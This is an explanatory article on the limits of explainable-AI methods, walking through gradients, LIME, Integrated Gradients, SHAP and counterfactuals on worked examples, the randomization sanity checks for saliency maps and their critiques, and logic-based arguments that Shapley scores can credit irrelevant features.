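# Limits of explainable AI: where explanation methods fail and how they are being tested and adapted

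## What explanation methods do and how they can fail

Explainable AI (XAI) is the set of methods for showing people why an AI model produced a given output. Such a model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, that a computer has fitted to training data. The largest models have many billions of weights. Anyone with access can run such a model and read its output, but nobody can follow the arithmetic closely enough to see why the model produced it. The demand for explanations is older than the term XAI. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, already had an explanation component.

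People want explanations for several reasons. Developers, for example, want to find bugs. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a program that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and classified 94% of unseen posts correctly. An explanation of one prediction showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either topic. The accuracy figure did not reveal this problem. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

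Auditors want to know whether a lender's model uses gender. Doctors and loan officers want help deciding whether to accept a particular output, and scientists hope to learn from the patterns a model has found. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, name three interests of the person affected by a decision: to understand it, to contest it, and to learn what would have to change for a better result next time. These different groups' interests can conflict. Martens and colleagues note that telling a refused applicant exactly how much income would have been enough also reveals the bank's threshold.

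### Explanations and interpretable models

One way to meet the demand for explanations is to use an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow its rule directly. The other is to produce a post-hoc explanation by running a separate procedure on a finished model without changing it.

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that courts, hospitals and lenders should use interpretable models instead of post-hoc explanations. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would be equivalent to the model and make it unnecessary, so a simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. One that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which. Rudin also disputes that interpretability reduces accuracy. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use in bail and parole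 decisions, uses more than 130 factors. A model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, predicts rearrest equally well.

Rudin's evidence on accuracy comes mostly from tables of meaningful features such as age and income. Nobody knows of an interpretable design for large language models, and Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) accept in *Position*, which Rudin co-signed, that post-hoc methods are often the only tools for these models. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) raise a different objection in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs testing like any other. Researchers had made this claim about attention, the mechanism by which a language network weights some words more than others, until later experiments cast doubt on it.

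### The basic methods on one loan decision

Suppose a lender computes

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt,

with both amounts in units of £10,000, and approves anyone who scores at least 5. An applicant with income 5 and debt 2 scores 4, and the lender refuses. The average applicant has income 4 and debt 1 and scores 5, just enough. This model is interpretable already, so it is easy to check what each method gets right.

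The gradient gives, for each input, how fast the score changes when that input rises and the others stay fixed. In this example it is (2, −3) for every applicant. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call gradients the natural analogue, in a deep network, of the coefficients in a linear formula. For an image, the gradient has a value for every pixel, and a heatmap of these values is called a saliency map.

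LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, needs no access to the model's internals. It makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model to the results, usually a linear one with few features, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. For text, the copies lack some of the words; for images, some patches are greyed out. If the copies are applicants with slightly different incomes and debts, LIME recovers the slopes 2 and −3. The simple model is meant to be accurate only near the input, and Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if the original model is highly nonlinear even there, no linear fit may be faithful.

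Gradients can miss an input's contribution, a weakness that doesn't show up in the loan formula. For example, a function might rise from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stay flat. At input 2 the slope is zero, so the input gets a score of zero, even though moving it from 0 to 2 produced the entire output. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients to fix this. The method averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline, or reference input, to the actual input, then multiplies that average by the change in the input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the average slope is ½ and the change is 2, so the input gets the correct score of 1. The scores always add up to the difference between the output at the actual input and the output at the baseline.

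With the average applicant as baseline, Integrated Gradients gives income 2 × (5 − 4) = +2 and debt −3 × (2 − 1) = −3. These sum to −1, the model's output for this applicant (4) minus its output for the average applicant (5). With a baseline of no income and no debt, the same method gives +10 and −6 for the same decision. Both pairs are correct, but each compares the applicant with a different baseline, so readers need to know the baseline to interpret the numbers.

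*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. SHAP starts from the average output and reveals the applicant's features one at a time. Revealing the income first moves the expected score from 5 to 7, and revealing the debt then moves it to 4. In the other order, the score goes from 5 to 2 and then to 4. SHAP averages each feature's effect over all orders, and here the effects are the same in both: +2 for income and −3 for debt. For linear models with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give a shortcut for calculating each effect, weight × (value − average).

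These scores match the gradient only because the applicant is exactly one unit above the average on both features. For someone with income 3, the slope for income is still 2, but the SHAP score is −2.

Counterfactual explanations give a small change to the input that would have changed the output, rather than scores. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a bank telling an applicant with an income of £30,000 that £45,000 would have secured the loan. In the example used here, an income of 5.5 would win approval, since 11 − 6 = 5. So would a debt of about 1.67, or an income of 5.15 together with a debt of 1.77. The last is the smallest change by straight-line distance, but it is not the most natural advice. Wachter and colleagues leave the choice of distance measure open and suggest offering several counterfactuals, taking into account what the person can change.

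Explanation methods agree on linear models but can differ on other functions, even simple ones. One example from Sundararajan and colleagues is a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit for the output of 1 to the first number, while the Shapley rule gives each number ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

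### What a good explanation would need

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model does, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the two must be kept separate. They say an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, because a judge who reads it will believe it. They add that people cannot assess faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need one.

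Checking whether people make better decisions with an explanation doesn't show that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when it highlights meaningful words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg also think perfect faithfulness is out of reach, for much the same reason as Rudin, but they draw the milder conclusion that researchers should measure degrees of faithfulness and find out for which tasks and inputs a method is faithful enough.

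An explanation is stable if it changes little when the input or the method's settings change slightly. Martens and colleagues give the example of an approximate SHAP calculation that yields different "important" features when rerun with another random seed. An explanation is informative if it narrows down how the model could behave more than the output alone does. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that an explanation that merely repeats the output is perfectly faithful but useless.

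A small change to the loan formula shows that an explanation can have one of these properties without another. Adding a ripple of 0.01 × sin(1000 × income) moves no score by more than 0.01, but the slope for income now swings between −8 and 12, and two applicants whose incomes differ by about £31 can get slopes at opposite extremes. The gradient is exactly right in both cases. It is also unstable, and it would count as unfaithful under a common criterion that Jacovi and Goldberg describe, which requires similar explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. For someone who knows that the model is linear, one score and one gradient determine the whole formula. Günther and colleagues prove that this information is lost once the model may contain arbitrary tiny ripples.

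### Four kinds of failure

In *Why do explanations fail?*, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) group failures by whether they arise on the system's side or the user's. System-side failures are misleading explanations, where the prediction is wrong or the explanation is unfaithful, and contradictory ones, where there is a conflict within an explanation, between explanations of similar cases or between methods. User-side failures occur when an explanation has an unsuitable form, conflicts with what an expert knows, or is faithful but leads people to wrong conclusions.

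The typology omits explanations that are faithful and consistent but carry almost no information. Contradiction is better seen as a symptom, since, as Bove and colleagues note, instability can come from the explanation method or from a model whose output really does change abruptly. A clash with expert knowledge need not be a failure either, since it can expose a fault in the model. That leaves four distinct failures: the explanation does not match the model, it matches but carries little information, people misread it, or it answers a question they did not ask.

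Two models can make similar predictions without using the same features. Rudin gives the example of models that predict rearrest, most of which use age and criminal history but do not use race explicitly. Both features correlate with race in the data, so a second model built on race could reproduce the predictions fairly well and "explain" that someone is a risk because they are black. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model containing race to COMPAS and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

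An explanation can match the model and still carry little information. Rudin shows two heatmaps of the same photograph of a dog, one with the evidence for "Siberian husky" and one with the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Both may correctly show which part of the image the network uses, but they don't show how the network uses it. Researchers who show only the heatmap for the correct label hide this problem.

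People can misread an explanation even when the method works correctly. An applicant who was refused a loan, but would get it with £5,000 more income, might see +2 beside income and −3 beside debt. The applicant could easily conclude that income is not the problem and that only paying off debt will help, mistaking the +2, which is a correct comparison with the average applicant, for advice. Bove and colleagues cite studies in which simply providing an explanation raised trust, whatever its quality, and others in which longer explanations seemed more plausible. Martens and colleagues point out that even data scientists can confuse why the system denied someone credit, which is a question about the model, with why that person is not creditworthy, which is a question about the world.

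An explanation can be faithful to the model and still answer the wrong question, and no test of faithfulness will catch this. Bove and colleagues describe a design workshop for a diagnostic tool in which many doctors said they would rather have alternative hypotheses than the feature scores the tool offered. Martens and colleagues imagine a rejected borrower who receives a list of the top 100 features when $200 more income would have been enough to get the loan. Counterfactuals can also be unhelpful, for instance by telling someone to be younger.

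### What researchers check

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that the field has worked in the wrong order, inventing methods before settling what they are for and how to judge them. They collected 617 papers on explainability from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the main machine-learning conferences, and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed. About 77% of the papers proposed a new method and 56% tested faithfulness, but only 11% formally defined their goal and only 11% included a user study.

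When Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of the answers by hand, they agreed with 88%. The three disagreements barely weaken the 77% figure, but in such a small sample they make both 11% figures rough. The shortage of user studies also partly reflects where they looked. In additional samples from a computer-vision conference and a language conference, the share was nearly 20%, and they note that such studies are more common at human-computer interaction venues.

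They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc methods, most of them in academia. Of these, 52.9% based their choice of method on ease of use and 29.4% on rigorous research backing. While 44.1% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation and 23.5% had not checked whether theirs were correct, 44.1% said the methods had helped significantly and another 32.4% said moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond, and that earlier research found practitioners enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. Feeling helped is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, as the punctuation example shows, but it does suggest that people get something from these tools, perhaps a prompt to look at their data again.

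Moshkovitz and colleagues answer three objections to putting foundations first. One is that many current methods are too flawed to be worth building theory on, so researchers should drop them and try new ones. They reply that foundations are goals and tests that could apply to any future method, which is broader than theorems about current ones. Another objection is that quick, unrigorous methods help practitioners now, while foundations may take years. They reply that principles will help more in the long run, but this is a forecast, and their own survey partly supports the objection. However, they do not ask anyone to stop developing methods.

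The remaining objection is that deep learning worked long before anyone had a theory of it, so explainability might mature the same way. Their answer to this is stronger. Deep learning had benchmarks that let everyone see predictions improve, but explainability has no comparable signal, so researchers often cannot tell whether a new method is better than the last.

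## Saliency maps that barely change when the model is randomized

Researchers who proposed new saliency maps in the 2010s often judged them by whether the highlighted pixels looked sensible. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test of whether a map changes when random numbers replace the network's learned weights, regardless of how sensible the map looks. A map that explains what the network has learned should change, but the maps from some widely used methods hardly did.

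### Computing the maps

An image classifier is a stack of layers. Each unit multiplies numbers from the layer below by weights, adds them up, and usually passes the sum through a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer gives a score for each class. In a convolutional network, a layer applies the same small filters at every position in the image, so each filter produces a grid of activations called a feature map.

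To get a gradient map, the computer works backward from the class score to the pixels, calculating a slope for each unit. Nothing passes back through a ReLU whose output was zero, since a slight change in its input would not change its output.

Guided Backpropagation alters this backward pass in one way: whenever a negative slope reaches a ReLU, the method replaces it with zero. For example, suppose a network with two inputs computes

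score = 3 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 × ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

and the inputs are x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, so that both ReLUs are active. The gradient is 3 − 2 = 1 for x₁ and 3 + 2 = 5 for x₂. Guided Backpropagation drops the −2, which leaves 3 for each input. If the top weights change from 3 and −2 to 1 and −4, the gradient becomes (−3, 5). Guided Backpropagation now gives (1, 1), which looks the same as (3, 3) once both maps use the same colour scale. Other random weights would change the guided result even in this tiny network, but the example shows how dropping negative slopes can hide a change in the model.

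Grad-CAM uses the feature maps of the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. It averages the gradient of the class score over each feature map to get one weight per map, sums the weighted maps, and sets negative totals to zero. It then enlarges the resulting coarse grid to the size of the image. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged grid, pixel by pixel, by the Guided Backpropagation map to get finer detail.

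### Random weights and random labels

For their main experiment, Adebayo and colleagues used Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. They replaced the weights of the output layer with random ones, then did the same for each block in turn down to the input, until no learned weights remained. They recomputed every map after each step. They also randomized single layers and repeated the tests on smaller networks that classified handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or pictures of clothes.

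Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, so both methods passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same on every network and dataset tested, however many layers were randomized.

The other test randomizes the labels instead of the weights. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labeled 7, until the networks reproduced more than 95% of these labels. A network can do this only by memorizing the images, and accuracy on new images was no better than chance. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of a model trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If its saliency map looks the same as that of a model trained on the correct diagnoses, the map cannot be explaining how a scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

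Gradient maps again changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation maps changed somewhat, but scores were still positive across most of the digit, so someone looking only at the maps could take them for sensible explanations.

Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, had mixed results. In the maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomized several blocks of the network. They also calculated rank correlations, which are 1 when two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The correlation stayed high if they ignored whether scores were positive or negative. With the signs included, it fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. The maps still showed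 where the bird was, but the division into evidence for and against the class had become arbitrary.

### Why the maps still look right

The bird remains visible because gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the image. The background pixels of an MNIST image are zero, so the product is zero there whatever the gradient is, and the map can only show the digit. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random numbers instead of gradients, the structure of the image dominated the result. Integrated Gradients also multiplies by the image when its baseline is zero everywhere, as it typically is.

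Convolution can also produce familiar shapes in saliency maps. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that applies a single filter of 3 × 3 pixels, passes the results through ReLUs and adds them up. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are active. In a uniform area, the same ReLUs are active around every pixel, so all the pixels get the same value. At an edge, different ones are active, so the edge stands out even if the filter is random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest, without proof, that something similar happens in deeper networks.

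"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using a model or training data. The edge detector's output looked strikingly similar to Guided Backpropagation maps, and sometimes highlighted the parts of an object that a person would expect a classifier to use. This similarity shows that people cannot tell by looking whether a map contains any information about the model, though it does not prove that Guided Backpropagation only detects edges.

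### Images on which Guided Backpropagation passes

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that whether Guided Backpropagation appears to fail the randomization test depends partly on the choice of images. An MNIST image contains only a digit. If a trained network and a random one both respond to the digit, a map that highlights it is correct for both, so the similarity between the maps is not evidence against the method. Many ImageNet photographs raise the same problem because they show one object in the centre. In causal inference terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers use for the test.

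Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to use something that a random network would not single out. In one, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, they added a rectangle or an empty circle to some of the digits and trained one network to recognize the digit and another to recognize the shape. They also placed pictures from two groups of ImageNet classes side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group, here the espresso.

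On all these tasks, Guided Backpropagation gave accurate maps that differed between trained and random networks. For the pair of pictures, the trained network's map highlighted only the espresso, while the random network's highlighted both halves. Plain gradients did just as well, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason in these results to prefer either method. They add that the randomization test may be too weak to distinguish between methods at all.

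Their evidence is mostly example images rather than measurements, and it covers only two methods. But Adebayo and colleagues concluded that some maps are independent of the model, and a few clear counterexamples are enough to refute that as a general claim. A narrower claim still holds. On an ordinary photograph of one object, the kind most users have, a Guided Backpropagation map may look the same for a trained network as for a random one.

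### Noise and surviving activations

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) starts from a conflict between randomization tests and blurring tests. A blurring test replaces the highest-scoring regions of an image with a blurred copy and measures how quickly the class score falls. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients on this test, although it does worse than all three under randomization. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also beat those three. LRP divides the class score among the units of the layer below in proportion to their contributions, and repeats this down to the pixels.

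The conflict persists in newer work. In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) found that 63% of the Guided Backpropagation scores fell inside the object on VGG16, a convolutional network, against 55% for Integrated Gradients. Removing the pixels ranked highest by Guided Backpropagation also lowered the class score faster. However, they selected the best layers for Guided Backpropagation but used default settings for Integrated Gradients, which may account for some of the difference.

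Binder and colleagues give two reasons for the conflict. One is noise. A common way to compare two maps A and B is the structural similarity index, which works patch by patch and includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within the patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and little remains of the factor. A method that drew random numbers and never used the model would therefore get close to the best possible result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so their good results may come partly from noise rather than from sensitivity to the weights.

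The other reason is that randomizing the upper layers leaves much of the network's computation in place. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers cannot make it relevant, so a faithful map should leave it blank before and after randomization. Areas with large activations also tend to stay important. Binder and colleagues compare two groups of activations, with those in one group at least K times as large as those in the other, and calculate the chance that the small activations contribute more to a unit after randomization. When the groups contain equal numbers of activations and K = 10, the chance is at most about 3%.

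Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized a layer of one such network, ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes remained correlated with the original scores. A faithful map should therefore also stay similar, so a method could do better on the randomization test only by becoming less faithful.

Binder and colleagues still agree that an explanation should depend on the model's parameters. They recommend using the randomization test only to decide whether randomization affects a map at all, not to rank methods by how much their maps change. They also concede that covering parts of an image is an imperfect test, because it produces images unlike those the model was trained on.

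Their arguments explain why a good map might change only partly, but they do not fully answer the criticism of Guided Backpropagation. By the last step of the original experiment, every trained layer had been randomized, so whatever the map still showed must have come from the image and the network's architecture.

### How the similarity measure changes the verdict

*qZACH-ViT* (Angelakis, 2026) describes a small classifier for medical images that divides each image into 196 patches and scores every patch as it makes its prediction. These scores form a built-in heatmap. Angelakis randomized all the weights and compared the heatmaps for 28 images before and after. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps are proportional to each other, was 0.963, which alone would suggest that the heatmap hardly depends on the weights. But the overlap between the top 10% of patches before and after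 was only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

Cosine similarity is misleading here because all the scores are positive and the map is smooth. Suppose two unrelated maps have the same average score, and the scores in each have a standard deviation of 20% of that average. Their cosine similarity is about 1/(1 + 0.2²), or 0.96.

The table shows four of the six methods Angelakis tested. RISE covers random parts of the image and records how the model's output changes. Lower numbers mean the map changed more.

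| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

By cosine similarity, the Integrated Gradients maps changed most and the RISE maps least, but measuring by overlap exactly reverses the order of the four methods. The rank correlations and overlaps therefore do not support Angelakis's claim that Integrated Gradients is the most clearly parameter-sensitive method on every measure. The low overlap for RISE does not establish that RISE is the most sensitive either, because its maps may have changed because they were mostly noise. On the intact model, its ranking of the patches had a correlation of only 0.011 with the effect of covering each patch in turn.

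Another option is to compare the calculations behind the maps, as *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) does. It treats the backward pass as a collection of paths from the output to the input, each with a probability, and measures the distance between two networks' paths from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). This distance rose towards the level for completely random networks as soon as randomization began at the top layer. Yet on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches, the maps from one variant of LRP kept a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals even after full randomization, because adding up the paths that end at each pixel hid the change. The paper accepts that the map still fails the test, which seems right, since users see only the map.

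### Larger vision models

In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) tested whether larger networks, which might learn more meaningful features, give better maps. They applied five explanation methods to 11 networks with about 7 to 303 million weights. The images were photographs of pets and two sets of chest X-rays, one for COVID-19 and one for collapsed lungs. Each dataset came with masks marking the animal or the diseased area, and they defined the quality of a map as its agreement with the mask. One of their two measures takes the K highest-scoring pixels, where K is the number of pixels in the mask, and gives the share that lies inside the mask.

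In 90 comparisons between networks of different sizes within the same family, the largest network was best in 11, smaller ones matched or beat it in 31, and 48 showed no significant difference. Most differences were small.

The scores were also low in absolute terms. Ranking pixels at random would score, on average, the share of the image that the mask covers. Depending on the network, Integrated Gradients scored 0.20–0.24 on the COVID-19 images (about 0.18 expected at random), 0.33–0.36 on the pets (about 0.30) and 0.02–0.03 on the collapsed lungs (about 0.014). Most of the networks nevertheless classified the COVID-19 and pet images almost perfectly.

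A low score does not prove that a map is unfaithful, because the network may be using something outside the mask, such as an artefact of the X-ray machine. The study covers only two-class tasks and greyscale images, and its largest network is small compared with the largest models of 2026.

Cedro and Chlebus also ran a randomization test, in which they replaced the weights in ten randomly chosen layers. Their score was 1 minus the absolute correlation between the old and new maps. They compared a ResNet-50 trained from scratch with one pretrained on ImageNet. Pretraining raised the score from 0.85 to nearly 1 for gradient maps and from 0.59 to 0.90 for Grad-CAM, so the maps depended more on the learned weights. Agreement with the masks did not improve consistently. Pretrained networks did better in 15 of 60 comparisons, networks trained from scratch did better in 15, and the other 30 showed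 no significant difference, although some of these involved a pretrained network whose training did not converge.

### Rejecting a method without certifying it

Adebayo and colleagues describe their tests as a search for invariances, changes to the model or data that leave an explanation the same. An invariance makes a method unsuitable for some uses. For example, a map that looks the same for a network that has learned nothing cannot help a developer find a fault in what a trained network has learned. Before rejecting a method, the developer should check that randomization changed the model's output, keep the signs of the scores if they carry meaning, and use more than one measure of similarity. Even then, the rejection applies to the kind of image tested and may not extend to others.

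Binder and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison that leaves out pixels the network does not respond to and the part of the explanation that passes through skip connections. But these corrections depend on the architecture, so researchers could no longer apply the same simple test to every network.

Passing the test establishes much less. Suppose someone rearranges the pixels of every gradient map in the same arbitrary order. The scrambled maps highlight the wrong places, but the rank correlation between the maps from before and after the model is randomized is exactly the same as for the original maps, so the scrambled maps pass whenever the originals do.

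## Shapley scores that credit the wrong feature

SHAP calculates its scores from the model's outputs, so unlike some saliency maps, the scores always depend on what the model has learned. They also have an exact definition, so researchers can check whether they would mislead people even if calculated without error. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva compared the SHAP software's results with exact Shapley values, using models small enough for exact calculation. The two rankings of features almost never matched. They then compared the exact values with a logical analysis of the same models and found that even the exact values could rank features in the wrong order.

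### The formula

For a model with n features, the SHAP score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features. The value function v(S) is the average output when only the features in S are known, so the last bracket is the amount by which that average moves when feature i becomes known too. The factor in front of it is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, each factor is ½.

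There are two ways to calculate v(S). One keeps the features in S at their actual values, fills in the others from all the data, and averages the model's output. The other averages only over data that match the features in S. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the second but often approximate it by the first, which gives the same result if the features are independent.

When features are not independent, Shapley scores can depend on how missing features are filled in. Suppose a model returns feature 1 and ignores feature 2, which is always a copy of feature 1, and the values 0 and 1 are equally common. For the input (1, 1), the output is ½ above average. Filling in missing features from all the data gives feature 1 the whole ½, but it runs the model on inputs that never occur, such as (1, 0). Averaging only over data that match the known features gives each feature ¼, because knowing one reveals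 the other. This credits feature 2, which the model does not use.

### A score of zero for the deciding feature

The next example avoids that problem because its features are independent. A model with two yes-or-no features gives

f(0, 0) = 0, f(1, 0) = 0, f(0, 1) = 1, f(1, 1) = −3,

and all four inputs are equally likely. The input to explain is (0, 0). Changing feature 1 alone does nothing, while changing feature 2 alone raises the output to 1. As long as feature 2 stays at 0, the output is 0 whatever feature 1 is. The averages are:

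| Known features | Inputs that match | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| None | All four | (0 + 0 + 1 − 3)/4 = −½ |
| Feature 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) | (0 + 1)/2 = ½ |
| Feature 2 | (0, 0), (1, 0) | (0 + 0)/2 = 0 |
| Both | (0, 0) | 0 |

If feature 1 comes first, it moves the average from −½ to ½, a change of 1. If it comes second, it changes nothing, so its score is ½. Feature 2 moves the average from −½ to 0 if it comes first and from ½ to 0 if it comes second. These changes, +½ and −½, average to 0, which is its score. The scores add up to ½, which is the output (0) minus the average output (−½). This doesn't show that the credit went to the right feature, because the changes in either order must add up to the difference between the same starting average and the same output.

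The average output hides several separate comparisons. When the features are independent, the SHAP score equals the average of the Shapley scores computed against each possible baseline:

| Baseline | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Average | ½ | 0 | ½ |

Feature 2 makes a difference in two of these comparisons, but the differences cancel. Feature 1 gets all its credit from the comparison with (1, 1), an input that differs from (0, 0) in both features.

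If the other three outputs stay the same, the score is exactly zero only when f(1, 1) is −3, but feature 1 wrongly outranks feature 2 whenever f(1, 1) is below −1. The example is a shifted and rescaled version of a small regression tree in *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024).

### Sufficient sets and relevant features

Feature 1 is the "wrong" feature under a definition of relevance that Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) take from logic in *Explainability is NOT a Game*. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing them at their actual values guarantees that prediction, whatever values the other features take. The set is minimal if removing any feature would break the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. Without minimality, every feature would be relevant, because the set of all features is always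 sufficient. In the example above, the only minimal sufficient set is {2}, so feature 1 is irrelevant.

Their main example is a decision tree with four yes-or-no features. It returns 1 when feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. Otherwise it returns 0. For the input (0, 0, 0, 0), it returns 0. Fixing features 2, 3 and 4 at 0 guarantees this output whatever feature 1 is. Leaving any of those three free breaks the guarantee. For example, if feature 2 can vary, (0, 1, 0, 0) gives 1. The only minimal sufficient set is therefore {2, 3, 4}.

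Yet feature 1 has the largest SHAP score in absolute value, 0.172, compared with −0.120 for each of the others. The output is 1 for three of the 16 possible inputs, so the average output is 3/16. Feature 1 is 0 in all three, so knowing that feature 1 is 0 doubles the average to 3/8. This effect disappears only once the other three features are known.

*Explainability is Not a Game*, the revised version published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2024, gives a less abstract example. A college predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. For honours students the prediction is always 1. For other students it is 4 for those studying arts who come from outside a city, 7 for those studying arts who come from a city, and 0 for those studying humanities or science. For an honours student from a city who studies science, honours status alone guarantees the prediction of 1.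 Yet honours status gets a SHAP score of 0, while city background gets 0.083 and field of study gets −0.5.

### How common the problem is

Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute Shapley score than a relevant one for at least one input. But this happened for only about 10% of inputs, and an irrelevant feature ranked highest, as in their decision tree, for only 0.16%.

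*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that functions with each of these problems exist for any number of features above a minimum of two or three, so the problems are not limited to small functions. The proof does not establish how common such functions are among models that people use. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) examines two published decision trees. An irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one for 151 of the 768 possible inputs to a tree that diagnoses meningitis (19.7%), and for 82 of the 486 inputs to a textbook tree that predicts whether a fruit is ripe (16.9%). On models built from five public datasets, the share ranged from 11.5% to 33.3% of the inputs tested.

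These calculations treat every combination of feature values as equally likely. In real patients, some combinations of symptoms are more common than others, so both the scores and the share of patients affected could be quite different in a hospital.

These models jump between a few values, whereas many real models change gradually. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) gives an example with continuous-valued inputs and outputs, but the function still contains jumps. The same group has extended the result to Lipschitz-continuous functions, whose output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input, and to functions that can be differentiated any number of times.

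The two-feature example shows that smoothness alone is no protection. The polynomial

f(x₁, x₂) = x₂ (1 − 4x₁)

passes through the same four points. If both features are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the four averages at (0, 0) are again −½, ½, 0 and 0, so the SHAP scores are again ½ and 0. The gradient, a much simpler method, is (0, 1) at this point and picks out feature 2.

### A wrong answer or a different question

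Defenders of SHAP can argue that its scores are meant to measure a feature's average contribution to the difference between this output and the outputs for other inputs, not the feature's relevance. On that reading, every number above is correct. Huang and Marques-Silva had received this objection, and they reply in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* that they cannot see any meaning for the scores that would not mislead a decision-maker when an irrelevant feature gets the largest score and a decisive one gets zero.

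Their own meningitis tree suggests such a meaning. For one combination of symptoms, the patient's age together with either the area of residence or the absence of vomiting guarantees the prediction. Petechiae, small spots of bleeding under the skin, are therefore irrelevant to it. Yet their absence scores −0.143, about three times the size of the scores for area and vomiting (0.045 each). In this tree, petechiae alone are enough to produce the predicted class, so their absence makes that class less likely on average. A doctor might reasonably want to know this, but would be wrong to conclude that petechiae would have changed this patient's prediction.

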